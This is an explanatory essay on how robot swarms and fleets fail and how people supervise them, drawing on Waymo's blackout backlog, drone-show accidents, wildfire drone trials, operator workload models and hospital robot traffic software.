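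The cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests for confirmation caused a backlog. The delayed answers added to congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It promised to tell cars about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and to revise its emergency procedures.

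Waymo's account omits how many cars stopped and how long they waited. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the taxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean freeing particular cars first. This is hard if the company's system treats each car as independent. Smith also suspects that poor handling of the queue may have made the delays longer than the staff shortage alone would explain.

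### What would also happen to a swarm

The misplaced show centre in Orlando was an error in a central plan. A swarm without a central plan cannot fail in exactly that way, but it would still need some settings from people, such as the boundary of the area where it may fly. If somebody sets that boundary 18 metres too close to the audience and sends it to every robot, the swarm will operate in the wrong place even though every robot follows its local rules correctly.

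The Melbourne wind would have been too strong for a swarm's motors too, although collision sensors might have kept the drones from hitting each other. A swarm could perhaps have reacted sooner. The ground computer estimated the wind from the drones' tilt and motor speed. Drones that made the same estimate on board could have landed themselves when the wind reached 8 metres per second, without waiting for a pilot to check the screen.

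Decentralised control also does not protect robots from losing shared infrastructure, such as a building, a power supply or satellite positioning. A hospital swarm without a server would still stop if all its robots relied on the same lifts and those lifts lost power.

The San Francisco backlog could happen in any group whose robots sometimes request human help. Suppose thirty hospital robots each request help from staff once an hour, and each request takes a minute to answer. This takes one person half of every hour. If a fire alarm then closes the corridor doors and all thirty robots request help at once, the last one waits half an hour, or longer if robots that have already been helped reach another closed door and send a new request. The average number of requests is therefore a poor guide to how many people the hospital needs, even without considering the limits of human attention.

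### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much shared causes limit the benefit of spare machines. Let $q$ be the probability that a given robot fails during a mission, and let $\beta$ be the share of those failures that come from a cause striking every robot at once. The probability of losing all $n$ robots is then approximately

$$P_{\text{all}} \approx \beta q + \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^n.$$

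The first term covers shared causes and doesn't depend on $n$. The second covers every robot failing separately, and it shrinks quickly as robots are added. If each robot fails in 1% of missions and a tenth of those failures are shared, then $q = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Robots | Chance of losing all, if every failure is independent | Chance of losing all, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
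| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 10 | practically zero | 0.1% |

Adding a second robot greatly reduces the chance of losing the whole fleet, but adding a third reduces it only very slightly. After that, the fleet is lost in 0.1% of missions however many robots the operator buys. Only making shared failures rarer can lower this figure.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every robot. The wind in Melbourne brought down 85% of the drones, and the wrong settings in Orlando led to the loss of fewer than 10%. More elaborate models give separate probabilities to the failure of two robots, three robots and so on, but they need data that hardly anyone has for robot fleets. The value of $\beta$ also varies with conditions. A value measured on calm nights, when wind causes no failures, can be far too low for a gusty one.

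Shared causes also make an accident-free record weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a fleet of 500 drones completes 30 shows without an accident. Those 15,000 individual flights are strong evidence that each drone is reliable. But all the drones in a show share the same wind, software and crew, so for shared causes the operator has only 30 trials. Even if each show had a 10% chance of a fleet-wide failure, there would be about a 4% chance of completing 30 shows without one. To be 95% confident that the risk per mission is below 0.1%, an operator would need about 3,000 missions without a fleet-wide failure, flown in the conditions the fleet will face in use.

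The pilot in Melbourne had flown more than 30 shows without an incident, and the operator had never cancelled one because of wind. The ATSB lists this record among the things that made it easier to go ahead.

### Does decentralised control remove the common failure point?

Engineers normally use "common-mode failure" for several machines failing in the same way from one cause, and the machines don't have to be connected. If thirty robots run the same program and it mishandles the change to summer time, all thirty fail at the same moment, even if they never exchange a message. A decentralised swarm can therefore have a common-mode failure, although Winfield and colleagues claim that it has "no common-mode failure point or vulnerability". Their claim is correct if a "failure point" means one component that everything else depends on, such as a central server.

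Winfield and colleagues describe swarm robots as "typically homogeneous" and give this as a reason for their robustness. Because the robots are alike and have no fixed roles, any of them can take over from one that breaks. But they also share the same software errors and security holes. Winfield and colleagues ask, among other questions about a proposed swarm, whether individual robots can be maliciously hacked. If the robots all run the same code, an attacker who finds a way into one can probably get into the rest.

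Decentralised control can spread out failures caused by a shared software error, because the error does no harm until something triggers it, and robots in different places meet different triggers. If 30 robots run a program that fails to recognise glass doors, the first to reach one gets stuck while the other 29 carry on elsewhere, and staff may have time to warn or stop them. A central planner with the same error could send every robot through that door. This advantage depends on the stuck robot not holding its neighbours back. Decentralisation does not help when a trigger reaches the whole group at once, as a gust, a date, a lost satellite signal or a faulty update can.

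This makes the claim too strong for a safety case. Developers who want to rely on it would have to list what their robots share. For each item, they would then have to show either that its failure cannot affect the whole group at once or that the group can fail safely if it does.

### Different software and staged updates

The most direct remedy for shared software errors is to give the robots different software. Suppose that half of the 0.1% risk in the earlier example comes from software and half from weather. If two teams write separate programs and each program runs on half the robots, an error in one stops only that half. If the programs fail independently, both will almost never fail on the same mission, so the risk of losing every robot falls to about 0.05%, nearly all of it from weather. However, because either program can fail, software is now twice as likely to stop half the robots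 as it previously was to stop all of them.

If thirty robots are divided equally between two programs and one program fails, only fifteen still work, which is too few for a task that needs twenty. Both programs may also fail together. The teams that write them work from the same specification, so if it omits glass doors, both programs may fail to detect them.

Testing a swarm that runs different programs costs more, because two programs that each work well alone may work badly together. For example, robots with one program might wait for an oncoming robot to pass while robots with the other wait for it to reverse. The proportions also change whenever a robot goes in for repair, so developers would have to test uneven mixes as well as an even split. Using different sensors may be a cheaper kind of diversity, because robots that navigate by laser can carry on in smoke or glare that blinds cameras,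 or cameras can keep working where lasers fail.

Staged updates limit the damage from a new error by updating a few robots first. A hospital might update three of its thirty robots, watch them for a week and then update the rest. This should catch an error that appears in everyday work, but probably not one that needs a rare trigger, such as a fire alarm. It can also miss a problem that emerges only when most of the group runs the new program. If the update closes a security hole, the other 27 robots stay vulnerable for another week.

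During that week the robots may also behave differently from one another. In an extreme case of a mixed fleet, two drones in Orlando did not receive the new show centre, so their position differed from that of the other 498. One precaution is for each robot to compare its program version and settings with its neighbours' before it starts, and to stay put if engineers have not tested that combination. Staff also need to be told what the software can do, since the Melbourne pilots had the right software but did not know its capabilities.

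### When it is safe to stop

Some shared failures will still happen, so robots need a safe stopping state that they can reach and stay in at tolerable risk when they cannot continue. The light shows had several ways to stop, but all of them had problems. In Melbourne, loitering needed more thrust than the motors could produce. The drones could also fly back to the launch site, but the ATSB notes that sending the whole fleet back would probably have caused collisions because the drones could not detect each other.

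In Orlando, the pilot decided that pausing the show and recovering the drones in mid-air would be more dangerous than letting them finish. The remaining drones finished the show and landed without another accident. Continuing was probably the least bad option by then, but a safety system should not leave a pilot with only bad options.

The last resort is to cut the motors, but this can move the danger elsewhere. At a show of 540 drones in Durham, England, in March 2025, one drone climbed to 196 metres, probably because vibration from a worn motor had disrupted its position estimate. It left the geofence, its motors cut out automatically, and it fell into a hedge 50 metres outside the safety area, according to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The fault affected only that drone. If a shared positioning error had sent a hundred drones outside the geofence, the same automatic cut-off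 would have dropped them all outside the safety area.

A stopping state therefore has to work in the conditions that make it necessary, and with every robot using it at once. Stopping early helps. In Melbourne, about 45 seconds passed between the wind reaching the limit and the drones leaving the launch area, and landing during that time would probably have saved many of them. But an operator who stops early will also cancel some shows, or abandon some rescue flights, that would have gone well.

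Failures are usually easier to handle with ground robots in a warehouse aisle closed to people, because the robots can just brake. A stopped robot stands on the floor with its load at rest, and the main loss is a late order. Unless something is burning, staff can take an hour to find the cause.

A stopped robot cannot run anyone over, but on an ambulance route it may keep a crew from reaching a patient, and the danger grows the longer it stands there. The danger also grows with time when a robot blocks the corridor between a hospital's ambulance entrance and its emergency department. A porter can push one stopped robot aside in perhaps a minute, but ten robots stopped in a line could take ten minutes. A risk assessment that considers one robot at a time would count each of these stops as safe.

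Smith thinks the standards for driverless cars have a similar gap. A highly automated car that can't continue is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself. Smith has argued for four years that the main standard on levels of automation should set a minimum for what counts as one. Smith suggests that a car that stops in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help arguably belongs in a lower class of automation.

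For robots on an emergency route, the better rule is to drive slowly to the nearest side bay and stop there. This requires reserve battery power, enough onboard sensing to find the bay without a network, and enough bays. If thirty robots head for ten bays at once, twenty will queue in the corridor that was supposed to stay clear, so the operator has to limit the number of robots on the route or build more bays. A robot whose sensors are unreliable has to brake where it is, and staff need a way to release its wheels by hand.

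Developers can test these arrangements by cutting the network for every robot at once, at the busiest time of day, and measuring how long it takes until a stretcher can get through.

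## Wildfire and search drones: what rescuers need and how many one person can supervise

A hospital robot that cannot continue can usually park, but a drone on fire watch has no equally safe option, because a fire can start and spread while the drone is on the ground. Winfield and colleagues describe a fictional but realistic scenario in which thirty large drones patrol California day and night for three months, looking for forest fires. Each can fly 1,000 kilometres and carry a large load of extinguishing agent. A small unit called the "swarm fire brigade" oversees the drones and helps direct missions when they find a fire.

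Thirty drones are few for California, which covers about 424,000 square kilometres. If each flies at 150 kilometres an hour and can spot a small fire anywhere in a strip 5 kilometres wide, it checks 750 square kilometres an hour. It would need about 19 hours to cover its share of the state, about 14,000 square kilometres. To pass over every place every ten minutes, the whole swarm would have to stay within 3,750 square kilometres, less than 1% of California. Winfield and colleagues suggest flying only in high-risk areas at high-risk times, though their reason is to save fuel. A fire anywhere else may burn for hours before a drone comes by.

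### The main risks and the rule of human approval

The paper's risk assessment gives a medium likelihood to collisions, crashes, badly aimed drops, misplaced trust in the swarm, surveillance, and confusion over who runs the drones. It gives a high likelihood to three other risks: the drones put out a fire that was lit deliberately, somebody uses them for another purpose such as war, or only countries that can afford them have them.

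The ratings leave out severity, so a fire service could not use them alone to decide what to fix first. A heavily loaded drone crashing onto a motorway is probably rarer than a drone soaking a barbecue, but far worse. The table has no separate entry for a missed fire. The paper mentions detection failures as a source of environmental harm, but they would also endanger people living downwind.

Unwanted firefighting is possible because firefighters sometimes burn undergrowth deliberately to reduce the fuel for later fires, and a drone could mistake such a burn for a wildfire. The assessment therefore requires human oversight before the swarm attacks any fire, so firefighters would watch the drone's video and approve each attack. As an alternative, the paper suggests that members of the public mark a fire as safe through an app. This would take less of the brigade's time, but it protects only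 people who remember to use the app, and an arsonist could use it too.

To protect privacy, Winfield and colleagues want the drones to process images on board, send footage only when they detect a fire or an operator asks for it, and delete the rest as soon as possible. They also want a flight recorder for investigations. These aims conflict when a drone misses a fire, because it will have deleted the images that could explain the miss. One compromise would be to keep encrypted images for a few days and let only accident investigators open them.

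### What firefighters asked for

For *Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics* (2020), Carrillo-Zapata, Milner and colleagues held discussions with 23 people from two British fire services and one Spanish one. Most were firefighters, but the groups also included a drone pilot and IT staff. The researchers explained what robot swarms are and described four uses: gathering information in a burning building, marking exits or relaying messages there, putting out a building fire, and putting out a forest fire. Participants filled in the same questionnaire before and after.

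The participants said their hardest problem is getting accurate information quickly. A crew may be called to a burning hedge and find a burning building, or be told that nobody is trapped and then find people inside. Over half the participants wanted robots to locate victims, assess risks, map the scene and set up communication links. Far fewer wanted robots to clear the way, rescue people or put out fires, and putting out fires was the only task that lost support during the session. Participants also suggested uses that were not on the researchers' list, such as having a group of drones blow smoke out of a building with their propellers.

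After the session, 15 of the 23 participants preferred semi-autonomous robots. They were happy for robots to search on their own but did not want them to make decisions, because small changes can have large effects in a fire. For example, a robot that opens a window lets in air, which may make the fire worse. One participant described a system that saves firefighters a thousand times, then fails once and loses a building or a life, and said the service would probably not accept that risk yet.

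Participants named six conditions for trusting a swarm. It has to be reliable; one participant said, "the first time it fails that's it, you've lost the cause". It has to be quick to learn, set up and maintain, and its operation has to be safe for the crew. It must not get in the way of firefighters or casualties. It also has to give clear, relevant information and store its data with timestamps for later investigations.

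A clear message can make human approval less useful if it leaves out too much. The person approving an attack on the fire can read "fire, 94% certain" in a second but cannot check it. A picture, with the wind direction and any controlled burns registered nearby, might take twenty seconds to review but would give that person grounds to refuse.

These are opinions about hypothetical robots, and swarm researchers ran the sessions. Only three participants wanted "many" robots beforehand, but ten did afterwards, and the presentation in between may partly explain the increase. Their preference for semi-autonomy is better evidence because they already held it before the session.

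A later study, *Use case design for swarms of firefighting UAVs via mutual shaping* (2024), analysed 18.5 hours of interviews with 15 firefighters from around the world. The most prominent use was a swarm that patrols high-risk areas for long periods and attacks wildfires in their first minutes. This suggests more willingness to let drones put out fires, perhaps because the interviews were about high-payload drones and wildfires. A forest fire a few minutes old usually has no crew inside it for a drone to endanger.

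### Fully autonomous firefighting in Alaska

The XPRIZE finals in Alaska tested almost exactly this use. Besides the ten-minute limit for putting out a fire, XPRIZE (2026) set a search area of 1,000 square kilometres and required the drones to leave decoy fires alone. Georgios Tzoumas, co-lead of AURA Foresight, one of the three finalists, also co-authored the 2020 firefighter study. In University of Bristol's *Bristol robotics experts reach global $5M XPRIZE Wildfire finals in Alaska*, he describes the team's approach as a combination of AI, swarm robotics and close work with firefighters.

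All three teams used one device to raise an alarm and another to check it. AURA put cameras on raised platforms to look for smoke, then sent a small drone with a thermal camera to tell real fires from decoys. Dryad's 170 ground sensors monitored the air for gases from a smouldering fire, and an observation drone confirmed the location. Anduril combined a sensor tower with patrolling aircraft, according to XPRIZE, and the drone carrying the fire retardant checked the fire again on its way.

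Detection used up most of the time. AURA won its award for detecting fire within the ten minutes, and Dryad reported up to 12 minutes for detection and verification, before any drone could drop its load. Dryad's suppression drone carries up to 100 litres, according to its release, and the company concedes that drones are largely ineffective once a wildfire is out of control, so a slow detector can make the rest of the system useless.

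With at most three fires per team, the trials could not show how often a system would miss one. Even a team that found all three would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that its detection rate was above 37%, because a system with that rate has a 5% chance of finding three out of three ($0.37^3 \approx 0.05$). A system would have to find 59 fires without missing one to show a rate above 95% with the same confidence. The fires would also have to vary, because finding 59 identical piles of burning wood on dry days would be little evidence of how well the system works in a damp valley at night.

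Three of the five finalists XPRIZE picked in January withdrew before the tests, Mouallem reports. One wanted to concentrate on selling its product. Another, a partnership between high school students and drone companies, had failed to get the US aviation regulator's approval for the capsule it planned to use to drop its suppressant, though XPRIZE would not say why the team withdrew.

Dryad Networks advertises that its drones have "no human operator in the loop", which Winfield and colleagues would not allow. But human approval need not delay the drone. Suppose a sensor raises the alarm two minutes after ignition and the nearest drone is 10 kilometres away. If the drone takes off at once and flies at 100 kilometres an hour, it arrives six minutes later, eight minutes after ignition. If the request for approval goes out at takeoff, a firefighter has those six minutes to decide before the drone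 has to wait. The request therefore has to reach the right person quickly, and that person must not be busy with another alarm.

### False alarms and missed victims

Suppose each of the 30 Californian drones judges 1,000 scenes a day and wrongly reports a fire in 0.1% of them. The software sounds accurate, but it produces

$$30 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 30$$

false alarms a day. If two real fires start each day in the areas on patrol and the software catches 95% of them, the brigade receives about 32 alarms, of which about two are real. At three minutes each, checking them takes just over an hour and a half. The brigade can manage that amount of work, but somebody who rejects 30 alarms out of 32 may get into the habit of rejecting them. False alarms will also bunch together on hot afternoons, when sun-baked roofs and rocks look most like fires and real fires are more likely.

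A second check of the kind used in Alaska can help. If it lets through only a tenth of the false alarms, three a day remain. If it also wrongly rejects 5% of the real fires, overall detection falls from 95% to about 90%. These figures assume that the two checks' errors are independent, which is doubtful if both detect heat. A gas sensor followed by a camera is probably better than two thermal cameras.

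In a search for people, a miss is usually worse than a false alarm, because rescuers move on once the map shows an area as searched. If a drone spots a person in the open on 80% of its passes, two independent passes would have a 96% chance of spotting that person at least once. But a person under a fallen roof may stay hidden however often the drones fly over.

One faulty drone can also make the whole swarm miss what it is looking for. Drones that search together share which strips they have covered to avoid searching them twice. A drone with a fogged lens still flies normally and reports its strips as searched, so the others go elsewhere. This is a partial failure, like the e-puck that could not move but kept signalling. Unlike the e-puck, though, the drone does not hold up the group, so the search appears to the operator to be going well.

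The map should therefore record how well the drones searched each strip, including visibility and camera condition. A second drone should recheck some strips at random. Developers can measure the remaining misses by hiding warm dummies in the open, under trees and beneath rubble. An average over all three would obscure a poor result for rubble, where a rescue service may need the drones most.

### Lost links, other aircraft and no rehearsal

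Firefighters in the 2020 study complained of poor radio reception in many places where they work. A drone waiting for approval may lose contact, and under the rule it then cannot drop its load. It could climb to find a signal or pass its request through neighbouring drones. If neither works, the fire keeps growing until another drone or a crew arrives.

A fire service could reduce this problem by approving some attacks in advance, such as those in a closed forest with no homes or controlled burns, on a day when all open fires are illegal. A person would then approve an area and a period instead of each attack. This is weaker than the rule in the risk assessment, because nobody looks at the fire before the drone acts, and the drone could drop 100 litres of suppressant on a hiker who had lit an illegal campfire.

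Winfield and colleagues suggest loitering as a fallback when the swarm behaves unexpectedly. The Melbourne show drones tried this and could not hold their position in strong wind, which is common in the worst wildfires. Loitering drones may also be in the way of helicopters and planes that drop water from low altitude, and the pilots may not see them in the smoke. If the pilot of a helicopter flying at 200 kilometres an hour announces its approach from 10 kilometres away, thirty drones have three minutes to get clear, and some of them may not receive the order.

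It would be safer for any drone that loses its link to leave by a fixed route at a fixed height that pilots and controllers know in advance. This would limit how far the drones could choose their own paths, and the route would need enough room to keep all thirty apart if they used it at once. The Alaskan trials are weak evidence on this point because staff of a specialised test range managed the airspace.

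Rescue services also have no time to rehearse on site. A warehouse operator can test robots for weeks in the building where they will work, but a fire crew may first see a building when it is already burning. Developers therefore have to test at many sites that differ in layout, smoke, wind and radio reception, and then state limits that a crew can apply on arrival, such as the strongest wind or the smallest number of working drones. Firefighters want as few checks as possible before launch, but the accidents in Melbourne and Orlando show that missing a check can be dangerous. The drones would have to run most checks themselves and give the crew a clear yes or no on whether to launch.

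### How many drones one person can supervise

Researchers who study how people work with robots estimate the number one person can handle with a quantity called fan-out. Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time, $IT$, is how long a person needs to put it right. The estimate is

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1.$$

If a drone can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can supervise $120/30 + 1 = 5$ drones. After dealing with the first drone, the operator has 120 seconds before it needs help again, enough time for four others.

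This leaves the operator no spare time and assumes that the drones take turns, but real requests come irregularly. In a standard queueing model, in which both times vary at random around the same averages, each of the five drones waits about 37 seconds for help, although the operator is idle a fifth of the time. This happens because requests sometimes pile up and at other times no drone needs help.

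The estimate fails when all the drones need help at once. If a gust blows all five off course, the last one waits two minutes before the operator starts on it. With thirty drones, the last would wait 14.5 minutes, longer than the whole time allowed in Alaska. Requests from Waymo taxis piled up in the same way during the San Francisco power cut.

Requests for approval can also arrive at once. A thunderstorm with little rain can start ten fires within minutes. If each approval takes two minutes, one person finishes the tenth after 20 minutes, when the fire may be too big for a drone. A second person halves the delay. The software could also put fires near homes first, but then its estimate of the danger would determine which fires burn longest, and the brigade would have to test that estimate as carefully as the fire detector.

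Fan-out suits robots that a person handles one at a time. An operator can also command a swarm as a group, and an order such as "search the north slope" takes no longer for thirty drones than for five. As Winfield and colleagues note, an operator may give orders to the whole swarm or take control of single robots. If group orders take $G$ minutes of each hour and each drone needs a further $e$ minutes of individual attention, the workload for $N$ drones is

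$$L = G + Ne.$$

Suppose an operator spends 10 minutes of every hour on group orders and 1.5 minutes on each drone's alarms, faults and odd behaviour. Thirty drones would keep that person busy for 55 minutes of every hour, leaving only five for an emergency. If the brigade wants its operators busy for at most 40 minutes an hour, one person can supervise up to 20 drones, and the Californian swarm would need two people on duty.

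The patrol never stops, so each post has to be filled for 168 hours a week. If each person works 40 hours a week, the scenario's "small unit" would need at least nine people to fill two posts, without allowing for illness or holidays.

The largest number of drones that one person has flown can be a misleading guide to how many one person can supervise. The Melbourne pilot could order all 500 drones to loiter with a single command, but the command did not save most of them. A developer who claims that one person can run a swarm should therefore test that person in the worst conditions, with several faults, several fires and a failing radio link at the same time. The test should record how long each request waits and how many the operator wrongly approves, because an operator under pressure can keep the queue short by approving everything.

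### Too much trust and too little

Whether human approval protects people depends on how well the operator's trust matches the swarm's reliability. With 30 false alarms a day, an operator may come to distrust the swarm and reject an alarm about a real fire. After a second check has cut the false alarms to three a day, the operator may instead trust the swarm too much and approve a false alarm caused by a controlled burn.

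An early experiment looked at how people judge a swarm with a faulty member. Pang and Liu (2020), in *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System*, showed 50 paid online volunteers videos of six simulated drones, one of which had a degraded motor. The drones stayed together by averaging their velocities. At each step, a drone with $n$ neighbours set its new velocity to

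$$u_i[t+1] = \frac{1}{n+1}\Big(u_i[t] + \sum_{j} u_j[t]\Big),$$

where $u_i$ is its own velocity and the sum runs over its neighbours. The faulty drone counted as much as any other and dragged the group off course. Pang and Liu's method, Trust-R, replaces the equal shares with weights that depend on how far people trust each drone's behaviour, so that a distrusted drone has less influence.

Each volunteer saw two tasks, with a mild and a severe fault, with and without Trust-R. In the first task, the swarm moved from one inspection area to another. It should have flown on a heading of 43 degrees but flew at 3 degrees and ended 20.6 metres from its target. With Trust-R, it flew at 46 degrees and ended 2 metres away. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.94 without Trust-R and 3.83 with it. The second task, a diversion to a car accident, gave similar ratings of 2.18 and 4.08.

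People clearly trusted the swarm more when it flew where it should, but they were much worse at finding the cause when it didn't. In the first task, 51% identified the part of the group that contained the faulty drone, and only 11% directly identified the drone. A random guess among six would be right 17% of the time, though the figures may not be strictly comparable. The volunteers nevertheless rated identifying the failed drone as fairly easy, at 3.75 on a scale where 4 meant "easy".

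This is a problem for Trust-R, which uses people's judgements of individual drones to set its weights. An operator who blames a healthy drone would reduce that drone's influence and leave the faulty one with more. The experiment took its weights from an earlier study of how people rate different behaviours, but an operator in the field would have to rate real drones through smoke while doing other work. The volunteers were paid two dollars to watch six drones on video, with nothing at stake, so the study cannot show whether a trained firefighter would trust a swarm of thirty too much after a quiet month.

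Winfield and colleagues review attempts to make swarms easier to understand, such as heat maps that show how confident the swarm is in its information. For fire watch, such a map could show which areas the drones have not checked for an hour, so that supervisors would not mistake them for safe ones. But a map built from the drones' own reports would still show strips as well searched even if the drone that covered them had a fogged lens.

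A brigade can measure over-trust directly by mixing test alarms into the real ones, as airport security does when it inserts images of weapons into baggage scans. If operators approve nine out of ten test alarms that show a registered controlled burn, the approval step does little to stop false alarms. The brigade also needs test alarms that show wildfires, to measure how often operators reject alarms they should approve. Otherwise, an operator who rejected every alarm would get a perfect score.

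### When it helps to wait

Human input can also do harm if it comes too early. A swarm needs time to settle after an order, and a new order before then can split it. Researchers call it "neglect benevolence" when a swarm does better if the operator leaves it alone for a while. Winfield and colleagues mention this effect but add that well-used human input can be central to a swarm's success.

Suppose thirty drones have finished one search and are gathering for the next. One of them receives the operator's orders and passes them to every drone within 100 metres. The farthest drone is 800 metres from it, and the distances halve every 20 seconds. If the operator orders the group to a new valley at once, perhaps twelve drones receive the order and leave. The operator then has to find the other eighteen and bring the two groups together. If the operator instead waits 60 seconds, the farthest drone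 is 100 metres away and all thirty receive the order. If reuniting the groups would take four minutes, waiting saves three minutes overall.

The fan-out formula does not account for this, because it treats neglect as harmless until performance becomes unacceptable. In the example, the swarm becomes more ready for a new order during the first minute of neglect. An operator who hurries between groups to keep up with the formula could interrupt each one before it has settled. A display showing how many drones would receive an order now, and how many in 30 seconds, would help the operator choose when to send it.

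If a helicopter is approaching, the drones have to leave immediately, even if they leave separately. The order to clear the area needs its own direct link to every drone so that it works while the swarm is still scattered. Developers can find the best delay for other orders by repeating the same mission and sending the order after 0, 20, 40 and 60 seconds. They should repeat the test with wind and lost messages, because a delay that works on a calm day may be too short when the drones take longer to gather.

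## Healthcare: delivery robots in hospitals and microrobots in the body

Researchers use the word "swarm" for both groups of delivery robots and groups of microrobots in the body, but a hospital would need very different evidence before letting each near patients. A hospital can order delivery robots out of a corridor, and a nurse can push aside any that don't move. Neither is possible with microrobots in a patient's blood, which are too small to see individually and too numerous to collect.

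### The IWARD robot nurses

The idea of a hospital robot swarm is about twenty years old. At the end of 2006, ten European universities, research centres and hospitals joined in IWARD (Intelligent Robot Swarm for Attendance, Recognition, Cleaning and Delivery), a three-year project with 2.8 million euros from the European Union, according to *Hospital Robot Design at DCU* (2007). Its entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database, describes robots that would monitor wards as a "dynamic swarm" and recognise patients who needed attention. With exchangeable hardware, the same robots could also clean floors or deliver food, linen and medicine.

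The most swarm-like part was how the robots divided up jobs. *Intelligent Robot Swarm for Attendance, Recognition, Cleaning and Delivery (iWARD)* (Teti, 2010) describes how a nurse would make a request as if in a chat, and the robots would negotiate which of them should do it. No nurse or central planner would have to assign the work.

The project planned three robot nurses, according to CORDIS's *European scientists to develop robot nurses*. Three robots can test a rule for sharing out jobs, but they provide only weak evidence about crowding. Three robots form only three pairs that can get in each other's way, while thirty form 435. Using robots to watch patients also carries a risk that delivery does not, because nurses may make fewer rounds. A patient who falls out of the robots' sight may then lie there longer than before.

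Hospitals have since bought robots for narrower jobs. Sengkang General Hospital in Singapore finished installing 37 delivery robots in September 2025, according to the manufacturer MiR's page *Sengkang General Hospital (SKH)*. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* reports that American hospitals are using robots on more routes to carry specimens, medicines and equipment.

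### How robots from different makers share a corridor

When Changi General Hospital in Singapore first used robots in 2015, it had to build special lifts for them. By 2022 it had more than 50 robots, including surgical ones, and could not build lifts to suit every brand (Wong, 2022, *New software enables different robots to communicate with each other*). The hospital and its partners developed RoMi-H (robotics middleware for healthcare), which lets robots from different makers share corridors, doors and lifts. They tried it at Changi and at Covid-19 treatment facilities.

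Singapore's Ministry of Health has recognised RoMi-H as the integration platform for all public healthcare institutions, according to Changi General Hospital's *RoMi-H Empanelment Programme 2025* (2025). Only certified companies may connect robots to the platform. The certificate shows that a company can install the software, but a hospital still has to check that its own combination of robots, corridors and lifts is safe.

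RoMi-H is based on Open-RMF, a set of open-source programs from the foundation OSRF. OSRF's *RMF Core Overview* explains how the software manages traffic. Each group of robots from one maker has its own fleet manager, which reports its robots' planned movements. A central database compares these plans. If two robots are due to come too close to each other, the database alerts both fleet managers, which then negotiate.

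Imagine a linen robot and a robot carrying blood samples that are about to meet in a narrow corridor. Each fleet manager first proposes the route and timing it would like best. Each then sees the other's proposal and works out the best plan that leaves room for it. This gives two complete solutions, one in which the linen robot waits and one in which the sample robot waits. A separate program, the "judge", gives each solution a penalty and picks the lowest. Changi General Hospital's *Robotics Middleware for Healthcare* (2020) suggests adding up the delays, weighted by the importance of each task:

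$$P = \sum_i w_i d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the delay to robot $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of its task.

If the linen robot would lose 40 seconds by waiting and the sample robot 15, equal weights make the sample robot wait. If blood samples count five times as much as linen, the sample robot's penalty rises to 75, compared with 40 for the linen robot, so the linen robot waits. According to OSRF's *Frequently Asked Questions*, parts of which date from 2020, the standard judge treats all robots as equal. Wong reports that under RoMi-H, a robot moving a sick patient goes before one delivering linen. A hospital that installs the open-source version would have to add such a rule and test it.

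Negotiation gets much harder as more parties join, because every party has to answer every combination of the others' proposals. Three parties need 15 plans, five would need 325, and eight would need 109,600. The planner can give up, which the developers call a forfeit. OSRF says that if negotiations keep failing, the robots will end up standing still, and a solution is then "practically assured".

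Experience in real buildings shows that robots cannot always be relied on to avoid collisions. In *Robots Continue Moving with Conflict Plan After Negotiation Forfeit, Creating Safety Concerns*, a user of the coordination software, alex-roba, complained that robots carry on with conflicting plans when a negotiation fails. One of the developers, mxgrey, replied in February 2025 that this was deliberate, because robot makers had given assurances that their machines could avoid collisions by themselves and because stopping one robot might delay many others. According to mxgrey, deployments had since shown that robots often have blind spots or react late, and that some emergency stops leave so little margin that dangerous collisions can still happen. Conflicts were hardest to resolve when the robots were already face to face. The reply gives no accident figures, but developers have little reason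 to exaggerate the faults of their own system.

The developers were rewriting the negotiation system so that every change of plan would need agreement from all other robots. A partially failed robot that stays connected but never answers might then hold up every other robot's plans. In the meantime, mxgrey recommended marking trouble spots as zones that only one robot may enter at a time. If a robot needs 20 seconds to cross such a zone and thirty arrive together, the last one waits almost ten minutes.

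### Doors, lifts and the division of control

At a door, the fleet's adapter (the program that links a fleet manager to the shared system) signals the door to open and lets the robot through only when the door is confirmed open. The robot then waits on the other side until the door has closed. At a lift, the adapter calls the car to the robot's floor, waits until its arrival and open doors are confirmed, sends the robot in, requests the destination and waits again before letting the robot out.

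A program called the lift adapter supervises these lift requests, according to Changi General Hospital's *Robotics Middleware for Healthcare (RoMi-H) Traffic Management and Negotiation* (2021). A second program translates them into commands for the particular brand of lift, so a hospital needs to write the translation only once.

These checks can fail. In *Sending robot back to liftlobby before boarding lift*, a user of Open-RMF reports that a robot tried to enter a lift while the doors were closed and the lift had not yet reached the robot's floor. One report doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a robot should confirm with its own sensors that the doors are open and that there is a floor behind them.

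The system is partly swarm-like and partly centralised. *The State of Open RMF*, a ROSCon conference presentation, describes the negotiation as peer-to-peer and adds that fleets can bid for tasks, as the IWARD robots were meant to. Each fleet also plans its own routes without information about what the other fleets' robots can do. But the negotiation takes place between fleet managers, each of which directs its own robots, and the traffic schedule, the judge and the control of doors and lifts are all central. By the definition used here, the system is a group of directed fleets that negotiate with one another.

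It also has a weakness common to central systems. Robots that lose contact with the schedule stop receiving conflict warnings and have to rely on the onboard sensors that mxgrey found less safe than advertised.

### Clearing the way for an emergency team

Open-RMF lets a robot with an urgent task take priority over others. The robot deliberately submits a route that conflicts with theirs, which forces a new negotiation, and the judge favours the urgent task. Changi General Hospital has also developed a tracking kit for beds that staff push by hand. The kit reports the bed's location, and RoMi-H gives the bed priority over delivery robots if a patient is in it. The traffic plan does not include beds without the kit or the people running beside them.

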